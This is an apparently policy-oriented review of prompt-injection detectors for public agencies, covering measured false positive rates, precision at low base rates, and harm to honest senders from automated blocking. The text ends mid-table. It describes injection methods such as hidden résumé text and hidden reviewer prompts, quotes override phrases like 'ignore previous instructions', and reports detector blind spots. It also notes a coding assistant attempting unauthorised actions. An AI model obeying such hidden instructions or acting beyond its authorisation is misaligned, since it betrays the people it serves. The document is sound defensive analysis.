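Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built two detectors to look for hidden text in 196,682 real résumés from 2019 to 2025, supplied by the recruitment company hireEZ. The rule-based detector picks out text that is smaller than 4 points, nearly matches the background colour, or leaves almost no mark on the page. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classifies each excerpt as attempted manipulation or an accident. The image-based detector gives GPT-5 pictures of the pages and the extracted text, and asks it to find words in the text that are missing from the pictures.

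To measure errors, Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on one of their two datasets and checked samples by hand. They counted a flag as correct if the text was in the file, was hard or impossible to see, and appeared from its content to be intended to manipulate screening.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
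| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, Zhang and colleagues estimate a precision of 86.1% for the rule-based detector and 92.7% for the image-based one. The honest résumés that only the rule-based detector flagged typically contained decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, or unusual headers and footers. The image-based detector's mistakes often came from GPT-5 labelling plainly visible text as hidden. Résumés that both detectors flagged were much more likely to have been manipulated than those that only one flagged.

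These figures may overstate how precise the detectors would be for public bodies. They cover only résumés that both detectors could process, and the image-based detector mostly failed on unusually long files, especially those with many tables, columns or small pieces of text. Grant applications and appeal bundles are often files of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the rule-based detector, which takes far fewer resources to run, on both datasets in full. It flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of one dataset and 0.91% of the other. Nobody checked all 2,030 by hand, but if the precision of 86.1% held throughout, about 280 of them were wrongly flagged.

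The true share of résumés with injections could be somewhat below the 1% that Zhang and colleagues report, or well above it, so their evidence doesn't establish that 1% is a conservative lower bound. They call it one because the detector may have missed some injections, but their count also includes the innocent résumés, which raise it. They found no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés, which suggests that misses are uncommon but is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the detectors would have missed about 1,800 cases among the 61,151 résumés that neither flagged, twice as many as they found.

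Most of the flagged résumés contained no commands. In 90.5% of those from one dataset and 95.7% from the other, the hidden text was professional content, such as lists of skills (the most common type), work experience, certificates or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction such as "ignore previous instructions".

Zhang and colleagues count the concealed keywords as prompt injection, but a hidden list of programming languages adds false or unseen evidence, not an instruction for the model to follow the applicant instead of the employer. The practice is also older than language-model screening. Between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text from the second half of 2019 through 2023. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants were trying to influence ordinary keyword searches.

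Detectors that work on text alone do badly on such files because they can't distinguish a hidden skill from a visible one. In a test on 10,000 résumés, 1% of which contained injections, Meta's PromptGuard caught 5% of the injections and a detector called PromptArmor caught 7%. A third, DataSentinel, caught 87% but flagged nearly every résumé, so its precision was only 0.9%. The test favours the two hidden-text detectors, since it included only injections that both had already found. Even so, an agency worried about concealed qualifications would need to examine the file as well as its text.

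In one dataset, résumés from applicants in Asia (1.29%) and Europe (1.23%) were also flagged more often than those from applicants in North America (1.01%). Zhang and colleagues do not break down their hand checks by region, so some of the gap could come from false positives. They also warn against using such differences to prejudge applicants.

### Is it hidden, is it an instruction, and who put it there?

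An official who sees a flag for hidden text may conclude that the applicant tried to cheat. That conclusion is correct only if the text is hidden, is an instruction to a model (or false evidence), and is there because the applicant wanted it there. A document can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, as some examples show.

| Text in the file | Hidden? | Instruction to a model? | Placed by the sender to influence the result? |
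|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable layer of a scanned letter | Yes | No | No |
| "Insert project name here" in a template's title field | Yes | No, it addresses the applicant | No |
| "Ignore my previous application" at the top of a form | No | No, it addresses the agency | Yes, honestly |
| List of skills in white text on a CV | Yes | No | Probably |
| "Give a positive review only" in white text | Yes | Yes | Probably |

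Software can detect hidden text fairly well by comparing the file with the page. Murray's tool first finds passages that resemble prompts. It then draws the small area of the page where each passage should appear, runs text recognition on the picture, and lists the words in the file that are not in the picture. It reports only the prompt-like passages that are missing from the picture. A searchable scan would usually pass, because its invisible words also appear in the scanned image.

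Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. It flagged three (0.092%), all false positives. The text recognition had failed on letters outside the English alphabet in two of them and on very small type in the third. The papers were fairly uniform in style, so a public body that receives mail in many alphabets could see a higher rate. The tool also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, and correctly ignored six whose prompts were visible. But Murray had collected most of these documents by searching the web for well-known attack phrases, which makes them easier to catch than an attack in new wording.

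Whether hidden text is an instruction to a model depends on what it means and whom it addresses. An official can usually tell by reading the passage, provided the system shows the exact words and where they were in the file, rather than only warning that the document contains hidden text.

The file often can't show who added the hidden text or why. Zhang and colleagues inferred intent from the content of each excerpt and did not contact the applicants. They reasoned that hidden text relevant to hiring is unlikely to be an accident. But the sample text in a résumé template is also relevant to hiring, and an applicant who typed over the visible parts might not know that some of it remained in the file.

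Sometimes another organisation adds hidden instructions to an author's document. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026 put them into the PDF of every submitted paper. The instructions told any language model to include two chosen phrases in its review, which exposed reviewers who had used a model after promising not to. Anyone who passed on one of these PDFs would have sent a hidden prompt that the paper's author did not write.

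People hide prompts for different reasons. Murray found many CVs with hidden instructions for the model to recommend the candidate, but also a prompt that asked for a story about Shrek and a donkey, and a paper with a prompt meant to detect AI-written reviews. The ICML 2025 organisers, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), condemned prompts that seek a favourable review but accepted those meant to detect whether reviewers use language models. NWO's ban covers prompts that applicants add to defend themselves against covert assessment by a chatbot. The same hidden sentence could therefore be acceptable at a conference but break a public funder's rules.

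Comparing several applicants' files may help trace the source of hidden text. If the same hidden sentence appears in all of them, it may come from a shared template. It may also come from a shared method of cheating, since some of the documents Murray collected contained the default wording of a public tool for hiding prompts in PDFs.

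## How many of the flagged inputs are innocent?

A detector that flags only 2% of innocent inputs can still be wrong about most of the inputs it flags. When injections are rare, 2% of the innocent inputs can outnumber all the injections.

The detector's precision P, the share of flagged inputs that really are injections, depends on the base rate b (the share of all inputs that are injections), the detection rate (or recall) R and the false positive rate F:

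P = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

The numerator is the share of all inputs that are injections and get flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all inputs that are innocent and get flagged.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 submissions, 1% of which are injections, and its detector catches 90% of injections and flags 2% of innocent submissions. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 injections and 1,980 of the 99,000 innocent submissions, so about 69% of the flagged submissions are innocent (a precision of 31%).

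| Base rate | False positive rate | Injections flagged | Innocent inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching more attacks barely raises precision. In the second row, a detector that caught every injection would still have a precision of 5%. For precision to reach about 50%, the false positive rate has to be as low as the base rate multiplied by the detection rate, which is 0.09% in that row. Shire and Kim calculate a similar fall in precision for their DeBERTa classifier, from 89% when one input in ten is an injection to 7% when one in a thousand is.

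If a person spends ten minutes on each flagged input, the 2,880 flags in the first row take 480 hours, or twelve weeks of full-time work, and 330 of those hours are spent on innocent people's submissions. In the second row, the reviewer works 348 hours to find 90 injections, nearly four hours for each one. In the last row, the review takes 32 hours.

### How rare injections are

The base rate for a public body is hard to infer from other settings. Most of the cases behind the figure of about 1% for résumés are hidden lists of skills, and injections are much rarer on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of attacks and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. This is a minimum, because a phrase search misses attacks worded differently.

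The search produced 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real injections, a precision of 43%. Many of the false matches were in tutorials, documentation, code examples or news articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in an HTTP header (information that a browser receives with a page but does not display) as genuine. Without those 5,408 matches, precision was about 30%, which is a better guide for letters and forms. Precision was this high, even though very few pages contain injections, because the search phrases were so specific that only about one page in 112,000 had a false match.

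The base rate can also change quickly. If a trick for hiding prompts spreads among grant applicants and the detector catches it, precision will rise without any change to the detector.

### Testing at very low false positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that a usable detector needs an extremely low false positive rate because most traffic is innocent. They therefore choose a target rate, such as 0.1%, find the threshold that produces it, and report how many injections the detector catches at that threshold.

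Detectors that score well on other measures can do badly on this one. Meta reported that its first PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but in Jacob and colleagues' test it caught 12.8% at about that rate. A common summary measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random injection scores higher than a random innocent text. PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also distinguishes ranking texts well from making acceptable decisions to block them.

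Jacob and colleagues also trained their own detector, based on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The table applies its detection rates to 100,000 submissions, including 100 injections.

| False positive rate | Injections caught | Innocent inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 50 | 49% |

Moving from the first row to the last removes 95% of the false alarms, but the detector then misses about half of the attacks, and half of its flags are still wrong. PromptGuard caught only 9.4% of attacks at the 0.1% rate.

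Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used separate data, as an agency would have to. The test had about 24,000 texts, so a rate of 0.05% means that at most twelve innocent texts were flagged, and a few more or fewer would change the rate noticeably. The rate at a given threshold also varies with the kind of text. A threshold that flagged 1% of innocent application data, in which a program combines its instructions with outside text, flagged 1.6% of ordinary chat messages.

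### Whether newer detectors do better

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors by the share of injections they caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Two of the three tests, AgentDojo and τ-bench, use tool outputs, the records that programs return to a model working on a task, such as a calendar entry or an order. The third, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

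| Detector | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The best 2026 detectors are an improvement for tool outputs. For an agency that mainly receives emails, the BIPIA column is more relevant. Only PIGuard does well there, and its training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts.

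Liu also ran the detectors at their default thresholds on tool outputs that were certainly innocent. Horizon-Labs flagged 0% in AgentDojo and 0.7% in τ-bench, while ProtectAIv2 flagged 30.1% and 66.9%. ProtectAIv2 had flagged only 1.2% of business emails, so a detector that rarely flags letters may still flag many case records. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password update.

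The tests are too small to establish whether any of these detectors has a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. AgentDojo supplied 339 innocent outputs, and a detector that flags none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%.

The small trained detector in *BrowseSafe++* flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of innocent web pages, depending on the page format. If 0.1% of pages contained an injection, at least 93% of the detector's flags would be wrong at the lower rate, even if it caught every injection.

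### Long documents get more flags

Many detectors accept only a limited amount of text, so the software cuts a long document into windows and flags the document if the detector flags any one of them. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates the false positive rate for the whole document from the rate p for one window and the number of windows N:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A false-positive rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document cut into 402 windows, assuming that errors in different windows are independent. Neighbouring passages are similar, so the real figure is probably lower, but it would still rise with length. To keep the rate for this document at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.0025% under the same assumption.

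An appeal with fifty pages of evidence is therefore much more likely to get a false flag than a short email. When a vendor quotes a false positive rate, an agency should ask whether the rate is per window or per document.

### Rates from live traffic

The most precise rates from live traffic are for related tools rather than prompt-injection detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that Anthropic ran on traffic to its Claude models from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The filter targets jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce content its developer forbids, and during this period it recorded its decisions without enforcing them. Its first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more accurate classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals would presumably have been correct, so the rate for innocent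 queries was probably lower.

Some users can be wrongly flagged much more often than the average. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier version of the filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a more difficult set. In a public body, the users flagged more often might be tenants whose lawyers write in formal legal language.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 0.4% false positive rate on 10,000 real requests from its employees' coding assistants, but that rate is for a classifier that judges the assistant's actions, not incoming text.

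The vendor Respan reports false-positive rates for injection detection from production samples of about 10,000 inputs. Pattern rules flagged 0.5% to 2% of legitimate traffic, rules with a small classifier flagged 1% to 3%, and a design with two language models flagged 2% to 4%. Respan's example of a false positive, "please ignore the previous email and look at the new one", is almost the same as the claimant's sentence. The vendor's own rough ranges are weak evidence, but they suggest that 2% is a realistic rate for the worked example.

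*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants to stop attacks and requests outside an assistant's purpose. The abstract calls the rate of wrongly blocked requests in production "very low" but gives no number. The 95.9% accuracy it also reports comes from a benchmark.

The best evidence on email comes from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a contest to attack an email assistant. The organisers had tuned each of their detectors to flag under 5% of innocent emails. They then ran four of them, with the same settings, on 1,000 real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A text classifier flagged none, a language model flagged 5.0%, and two versions of a detector called TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. If a detector flags 5% of innocent emails and catches 90% of injections, and 0.1% of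 emails contain an injection, 98% of the emails it flags will be innocent.

### Why benchmark accuracy can't supply the answer

Many benchmarks contain about as many attacks as innocent texts. On such a benchmark, the detector in the worked example would have a precision of 98%, but in an inbox where one submission in a thousand is an injection, its precision would be 4%. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector classifies correctly, can also mislead, because a detector that never flagged anything in that inbox would be 99.9% accurate.

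An agency could correct a benchmark's precision for its own base rate if the detector's detection and false positive rates stayed the same, but they often change with the text. When the detector is a language model, they also change with the wording of its instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested one such detector with four wordings. The least sensitive wording caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of innocent texts. The most sensitive caught 93% and flagged 18.9% of innocent texts. It also flagged 91.1% of innocent BIPIA emails.

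A detector can also learn to recognise the setting of the attacks in its training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes, which are classifiers that work from the main model's internal activity. Probes trained on standard data flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", innocent counterparts of the attacked examples. Training on clean twins cut this to 17%. In applications absent from the training data, training on clean twins cut the rate from 57% to 22%, so an agency with an unfamiliar kind of document would benefit less.

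*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 for a pattern-based filter on a small, hand-written test set. It warns against treating the figure as a rate for real traffic without a separate, representative sample.

### What an agency has to measure on its own mail

The false positive rate is the easiest figure to obtain. Letters that arrived before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, contain practically no injections, so an agency can run the detector on its archive of them and count nearly every flag as false. It should add a random sample of recent mail, because forms change and more people now write with translation software or a chatbot. If the detector flags none of n innocent documents, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so the agency needs at least 3,000 innocent documents to support a claim that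 the rate is below 0.1%. It would also need separate counts for each language and document type to find any with a high rate.

The agency can measure precision by running the detector in shadow mode on all incoming mail and having staff check a random sample of the flagged inputs. Pal and colleagues ran their filter this way after deployment and used legitimate requests from that period to improve its rules.

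Missed injections are much harder to count. At a base rate of 0.1%, the detector in the worked example misses ten injections among 97,912 unflagged submissions. Staff who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any. They would have a better chance with inputs that scored just below the threshold or that a second detector of a different design flags.

The agency can also plant known injections in copies of real letters and count how many the detector catches. Liu did this with product names in τ-bench's shop database. The result applies only to the kinds of attack the tester thought of. Liu also treats such detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who knows the detector can adapt.

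Real misses are more informative, but an agency may collect very few. Anthropic had 52 real cases in which its coding assistant attempted something its user had not authorised, and its classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. An agency that discovers an injection months later, through an audit or an appeal, can count it only if it has kept the original file and the detector's score.

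## What happens to legitimate users whose input is refused?

A false positive does no harm until the system acts on it. The harm then depends on what the sender needed and how soon they find out. There are few direct figures on refusals by injection detectors in public services. But public bodies have used other automatic checks for years, and the effects on honest people are well documented for two of them: fraud screening of unemployment claims in California and Michigan, and email security in US federal contracting.

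### What each sender stands to lose

| Sender | Possible loss | When the sender might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user with a question | Time, or a wrong guess at the rules | At once, from an error message |
| Benefit claimant correcting a form | A late, reduced or mistaken payment | When the decision arrives |
| Grant applicant | The deadline, and perhaps a reputation for honesty | After the deadline, possibly when the results come out |
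| Respondent to a consultation | A say in the outcome | Probably never |

These entries are inferences from how such services usually work, and the loss can vary a lot within a row. Someone who asks a chatbot when an office opens loses a minute, but someone who asks whether a part-time job affects a benefit, gets an error and then guesses could lose much more. Some of these refusals are avoidable. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) simulated a government chatbot that flags some doubtful messages instead of blocking them, and the share of legitimate messages it blocked fell from 13.8% to 2.9%.

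The claimant with two forms could end up in debt. If the first form understated their earnings, the agency pays too much and later asks for the money back. Its records then contain the incorrect form and no sign that the claimant tried to correct it.

### Why a block is harder to recover from than a model's refusal

A model that declines a request has at least processed the text, so it can explain the problem, answer the rest of the message or ask what the person meant. If the claimant replies "I mean my old form", the model can interpret the reply together with the first message.

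A detector of the kind Shire and Kim tested keeps no record of earlier requests, so it treats the claimant's explanation as a new, unrelated input. If the explanation quotes the blocked sentence, the detector may block the explanation too. Sending the same file again won't help, because a fixed classifier gives the same text the same score. The block also covers the whole input, so one flagged sentence can stop a forty-page appeal.

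The error message often makes this worse. Suppose it reads "We could not process your submission. Please check it and try again." The claimant would check the dates, the spelling and the file size, and find nothing wrong. Operators have a reason to be vague, since a message that named the suspicious words would help an attacker remove them. But an attacker expects a filter and can try dozens of variations, while the claimant doesn't know one exists. The agency could at least explain, without naming the words, that a security check stopped the submission and that no official has read it.

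Earlier systems had similar faults. Michigan's Auditor General found that the state's unemployment agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

### Bids that government filters stopped

In US federal contracting, an agency generally can't consider a bid that arrives after the deadline. Rick Aviation, a company bidding to supply jet fuel at a Virginia airport, emailed its proposal a day early. Within a minute it received an automatic confirmation that the message had been "successfully delivered", as the National Law Review recounts. But the defence agency that manages the buyer's email security had quarantined the message because Rick Aviation's internet domain lacked a properly configured record of the servers allowed to send its mail. The defence agency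 didn't tell the company, and a competitor won the contract.

The Court of Federal Claims denied Rick Aviation's protest. According to *Late Is Late Even When a Government Firewall Captures Your Proposal* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the court held that an agency can't accept a bid unless the designated office receives it before the award. The firm expects that more bidders may have this problem as the government adds cybersecurity controls and AI-supported processes.

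The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also rules on contract disputes, has reached similar decisions. In one case, a vendor emailed a quotation to the Department of Commerce on time and to the correct address, but the department's server quarantined it and staff found it well after the award. GAO denied the vendor's protest because the record contained no evidence of a systemic failure or of the server blocking any other vendor's quotation. This puts a single affected vendor in a weak position, because the agency holds the evidence about other vendors' email.

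In a case much like the claimant's, the consulting firm Guidehouse sent a revised proposal in six emails, and an intelligence agency's security system rejected the sixth. Crowell & Moring's *The Agency's Email Server Ate My Proposal!* explains that the missing email contained a new version of a section the agency had rated unacceptable. The old rating stood, which made Guidehouse ineligible.

A filter can also stop a complaint. PubKGroup describes how LinQuest emailed a protest on time after an agency excluded it from a competition for a contract. A firewall blocked and deleted the message, and the agency rejected the second copy as late. SmallGovCon's *Agency Spam Filter Excludes Proposal; Offeror Loses Protest* describes a 2016 case in which the Treasury's spam filter stopped a bid for cybersecurity services. Ordinary cybersecurity vocabulary can also trigger injection detectors.

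*When Submitting a Proposal, Late Is Late*, from Government Contracts Issue Update, reports an earlier ruling in the bidder's favor. The Court of Federal Claims found it unreasonable to treat a timely bid as late when the agency's security server had caught it. That bidder protested before the award, while Rick Aviation protested after it, so finding out early that a bid was blocked may make a difference.

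These cases are a good guide to what could happen to a grant applicant, who also faces a fixed deadline and may not be notified by the gateway. But Rick Aviation could correct its domain settings permanently, whereas an injection detector reacts to wording, which changes with every submission. Contract rules also protect rival bidders from unfair treatment. A benefits office has no rival claimant to protect, so it has less reason to be strict about a document its own filter held up.

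### Stopped payments in California

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, hired a consultant to check nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million of them, and EDD stopped payment without first notifying the claimants, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022). More than half of the flagged claims, 600,000, turned out to be legitimate. Those claimants received nothing for several weeks while they proved their identity. At the state's average benefit of about $330 a week, a three-week stop would leave a person about $1,000 short.

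The number of innocent claimants was probably higher than 600,000, because many people never responded. In February 2021, *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* (Pacific Coast Business Times) reported that about 409,000 of the 1.1 million people told to verify their identity had done so. About 454,000 had never opened the email, and 71,000 had given up or couldn't complete the check.

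EDD counted state claims as fraud when the worker didn't confirm their identity. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on the budget, objects that some of these workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, while others may have given up in frustration after failing to send in documents. An agency with an injection detector could make the same mistake, because an honest sender who never tries again looks the same in its logs as an attacker who has given up.

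The California State Auditor (2021) found that EDD didn't measure how well any of its fraud tools worked, and so didn't know whether ineffective ones were delaying payments to legitimate claimants.

EDD also disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic, about one in four, because it had not received or processed additional information, usually identity documents, in time. At the time, each of its field offices had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of these claimants appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of those cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the rate might be lower for the others. Only about 6% appealed, so appeals are a poor way to find out how many refusals were wrong.

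EDD also left these disqualifications out of its reports to the legislature, which gave a total of 705,000 denials for the same period. It had counted only people who failed the eligibility rules, not those who failed procedural ones. An agency could omit blocks by an injection detector even more easily, because no official decides to refuse the input.

Like an injection detector that rejects input automatically, California's EDD acted on a flag before hearing from the person, who then had to put things right. However, fraud was much more common than injections are likely to be, particularly in the temporary federal programmes that EDD ran at the time. EDD's claimants also had two advantages over someone whose document a detector blocks. They could notice that their money had stopped, and they had the definite task of proving who they were, while a person refused because of the word "ignore"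 has nothing comparable to prove.

### Accusations of fraud in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties, in many cases without any human decision. The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which the person had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. An often-quoted error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

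In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly flagged benefits the claimant wasn't entitled to but had wrongly classified a mistake as fraud. An official who sees a flag for white text in a CV, or for the word "ignore" in a letter, could make the same error.

The agency seized wages and tax refunds from people it had falsely accused, according to the State of Michigan (2022). One of them told Michigan Public (2022) that they had to "work overtime 12 hours a day" once the state began taking the money. Michigan Public reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

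Compensation was slow and reached few of them. The class action began in 2015, and a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The state's supreme court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and a settlement of a separate federal lawsuit later formalized that change (State of Michigan, 2017, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*).

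As in California, few people had challenged the decisions. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, even though the penalties were severe and the review overturned most of the computer's findings.

The Michigan case is a warning about what an agency might do after an injection detector flags a document, since refusing the document does not itself take money from the sender or fine them. The two situations become similar if the agency stores the flag on the person's file, passes it to a fraud team or counts it against a later application. Even an error message such as "malicious content detected" implies that the sender did something wrong.

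### A view missing from a consultation

Governments can use language models to summarise consultation responses, and a detector that removes a response can change the summary. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested a defence for a system that combines a few people's opinions into a consensus statement. The opinions came from a UK experiment with questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. A detector checks each opinion, and the system replaces any flagged one with "Opinion Deleted" and calculates the majority from the rest.

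If three people support a proposal and two oppose it, and the detector wrongly deletes one supporter's input, the count becomes two against two, which the system classifies as ambiguous instead of as majority support. The false positive excludes one person's opinion and changes the result for the whole group.

In the test, the best of the three detectors, the language model GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, flagged 99.3% of the injections and none of the genuine opinions. The complete defence still changed about 15% of outcomes when there was no attack. Since the detector had deleted no genuine opinions, the changes presumably came from the later steps, which reduce each opinion to a position and a few bullet points and use a retrained model to write the statement.

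A real consultation could be harder than the test. The test injections were variations on 40 handwritten texts. The detector's instructions also forbid participants to mention AI, prompts or any technical process in the system. Someone responding to a consultation on government use of AI could hardly avoid mentioning AI, and someone who writes "I want a person to read this, not a computer" might also break the rule.

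Gudiño-Rosero also tried a set of grammar rules that treats an opinion as an injection if it contains more than one command. "Build more homes and cap rents" contains two, and is a normal thing to write to a government. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard performed much better than they did, but a simple filter like the grammar rules could easily single out people who phrase their political opinions as demands.

### Who is likelier to be refused

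Some groups seem more likely than others to write text that detectors flag, but the evidence is much stronger for people writing about security or law than for the other groups.

| Group | Why a detector might flag their text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People describing security or legal matters | The subject shares vocabulary with attacks | Measured on test texts |
| People reporting scams | They quote the scammer's commands | Inferred |
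| Second-language writers | They may use blunt commands or literal translations | Inferred |
| Users of assistive technology | Dictated commands or hidden descriptions may end up in the text | Inferred |

The first row is based on Shire and Kim's stress tests. They show that the subject a person writes about can raise the risk of refusal, but they don't measure how often a detector would refuse a tenant's solicitor or a victim of hacking.

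A person reporting a scam might quote a message such as "Disregard the letter from your bank and follow the instructions below." The detector cannot reliably distinguish complaining about this command from giving it. Khodayari and colleagues found false matches in tutorials and news articles, which offers some indirect support for this. The scam message could also contain a real injection aimed at the victim's own AI assistant. The detector would then classify the text correctly, but an agency that counted the flag as a success would overlook the honest person it had turned away.

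Dictation software can fail to recognise a spoken command such as "delete that" and type it into the letter instead. Descriptions added to files for blind readers can look like hidden instructions. How often either leads to a refusal would depend on the detector and the software, and an agency could measure this by testing documents made with common assistive tools.

Second-language writers may also find it harder to recover from a refusal. A team appointed by California's governor found that EDD offered little or no help to people whose first language wasn't English, and that even fluent English speakers struggled to understand its notices. This doesn't show that a detector would refuse second-language writers more often.

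### When trying again is cheap

Supporters of automatic refusal can reply that a legitimate user only has to rephrase the message or call. For many chatbot questions this is a good argument, because the user sees the error immediately and usually has no deadline.

Rephrasing is less dependable when the person doesn't know what to change. Few of the false positives that Shire and Kim examined were borderline, so replacing one word might not be enough to get below the threshold. Repeated attempts could also get the person locked out if the operator blocks users after several refused messages, since an honest person trying different wordings looks much like an attacker doing the same.

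Someone who files a document won't resend it if they don't know it was refused. Rick Aviation had a full day to resend its bid, but the delivery receipt gave it no reason to. Rephrasing doesn't help either when the document is evidence.

Phoning the agency helps refused users only if someone answers. During the pandemic, fewer than 1% of callers to California's unemployment call centres reached a member of staff, and few of those who did could resolve their problem. Those months were exceptional, and most agencies normally answer far more of their calls. But a detector can also produce many false positives at once, for example when an agency updates it and the new version flags a phrase in a popular template. Everyone who used the template would then call in the same week.

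A caller who gets through needs an official who can find the refused message, read it and accept it with its original date. The official can't do this if the gateway has deleted the message, as the firewall did with LinQuest's protest.

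## How much protection is given up when flagged inputs are not refused?

Refusing every flagged input turns honest people away, but the security case for it is strong. A refusal takes effect immediately, at any hour, and needs no staff. The model never reads the text, so an injection that the detector catches can't distort a summary, expose another person's record or change a payment, and nobody has to work out afterwards what the model did. Refusal also works at high volume. Patil lists overloading the defences among the aims of people who attack government chatbots, and ten thousand hostile messages in one night would swamp a review queue but not an automatic filter.

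The case for automatic rejection is strongest where the model can act by itself. If it can send emails or edit records, it may act on a flagged input before anyone reviews it. A caseworker who sees the flag on Monday can't take back an email the model sent on Saturday.

Refusing flagged inputs stops only the injections that the detector catches. The rest reach the model whatever the agency does with flagged inputs. The protection an agency gives up by not refusing therefore depends on what happens to the injections the detector has caught.

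### Flagging exposes the model and holding does not

Suppose again that an agency receives 100,000 submissions, of which 100 are injections, and that its detector flags 90 of the injections and 2% of the other submissions.

| Response to a flag | Injections the model reads | Innocent submissions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 10 | 1,998 |
| Hold for review | 10, plus any that a reviewer releases by mistake | Only those that a reviewer refuses by mistake |
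| Flag and continue | 100, of which 90 carry a flag | None |

Holding flagged inputs for human review gives up very little protection if the reviewers are accurate, but it takes staff time and delays the response. Patil estimates that passing a chatbot conversation to a person adds 2 to 15 minutes. Some chatbot users would give up in that time, but the wait hardly matters for a form that takes weeks to process.

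A person may review flagged inputs under either holding or flag-and-continue, so an agency whose contract promises "human review" should check whether that review comes before or after the model reads the text.

### How many of the caught injections would have worked

A model that reads an injection doesn't necessarily follow it. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested three unguarded models on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The table applies those results to the 90 caught injections.

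| Model | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Expected successes among 90 caught injections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | Fewer than 1 |
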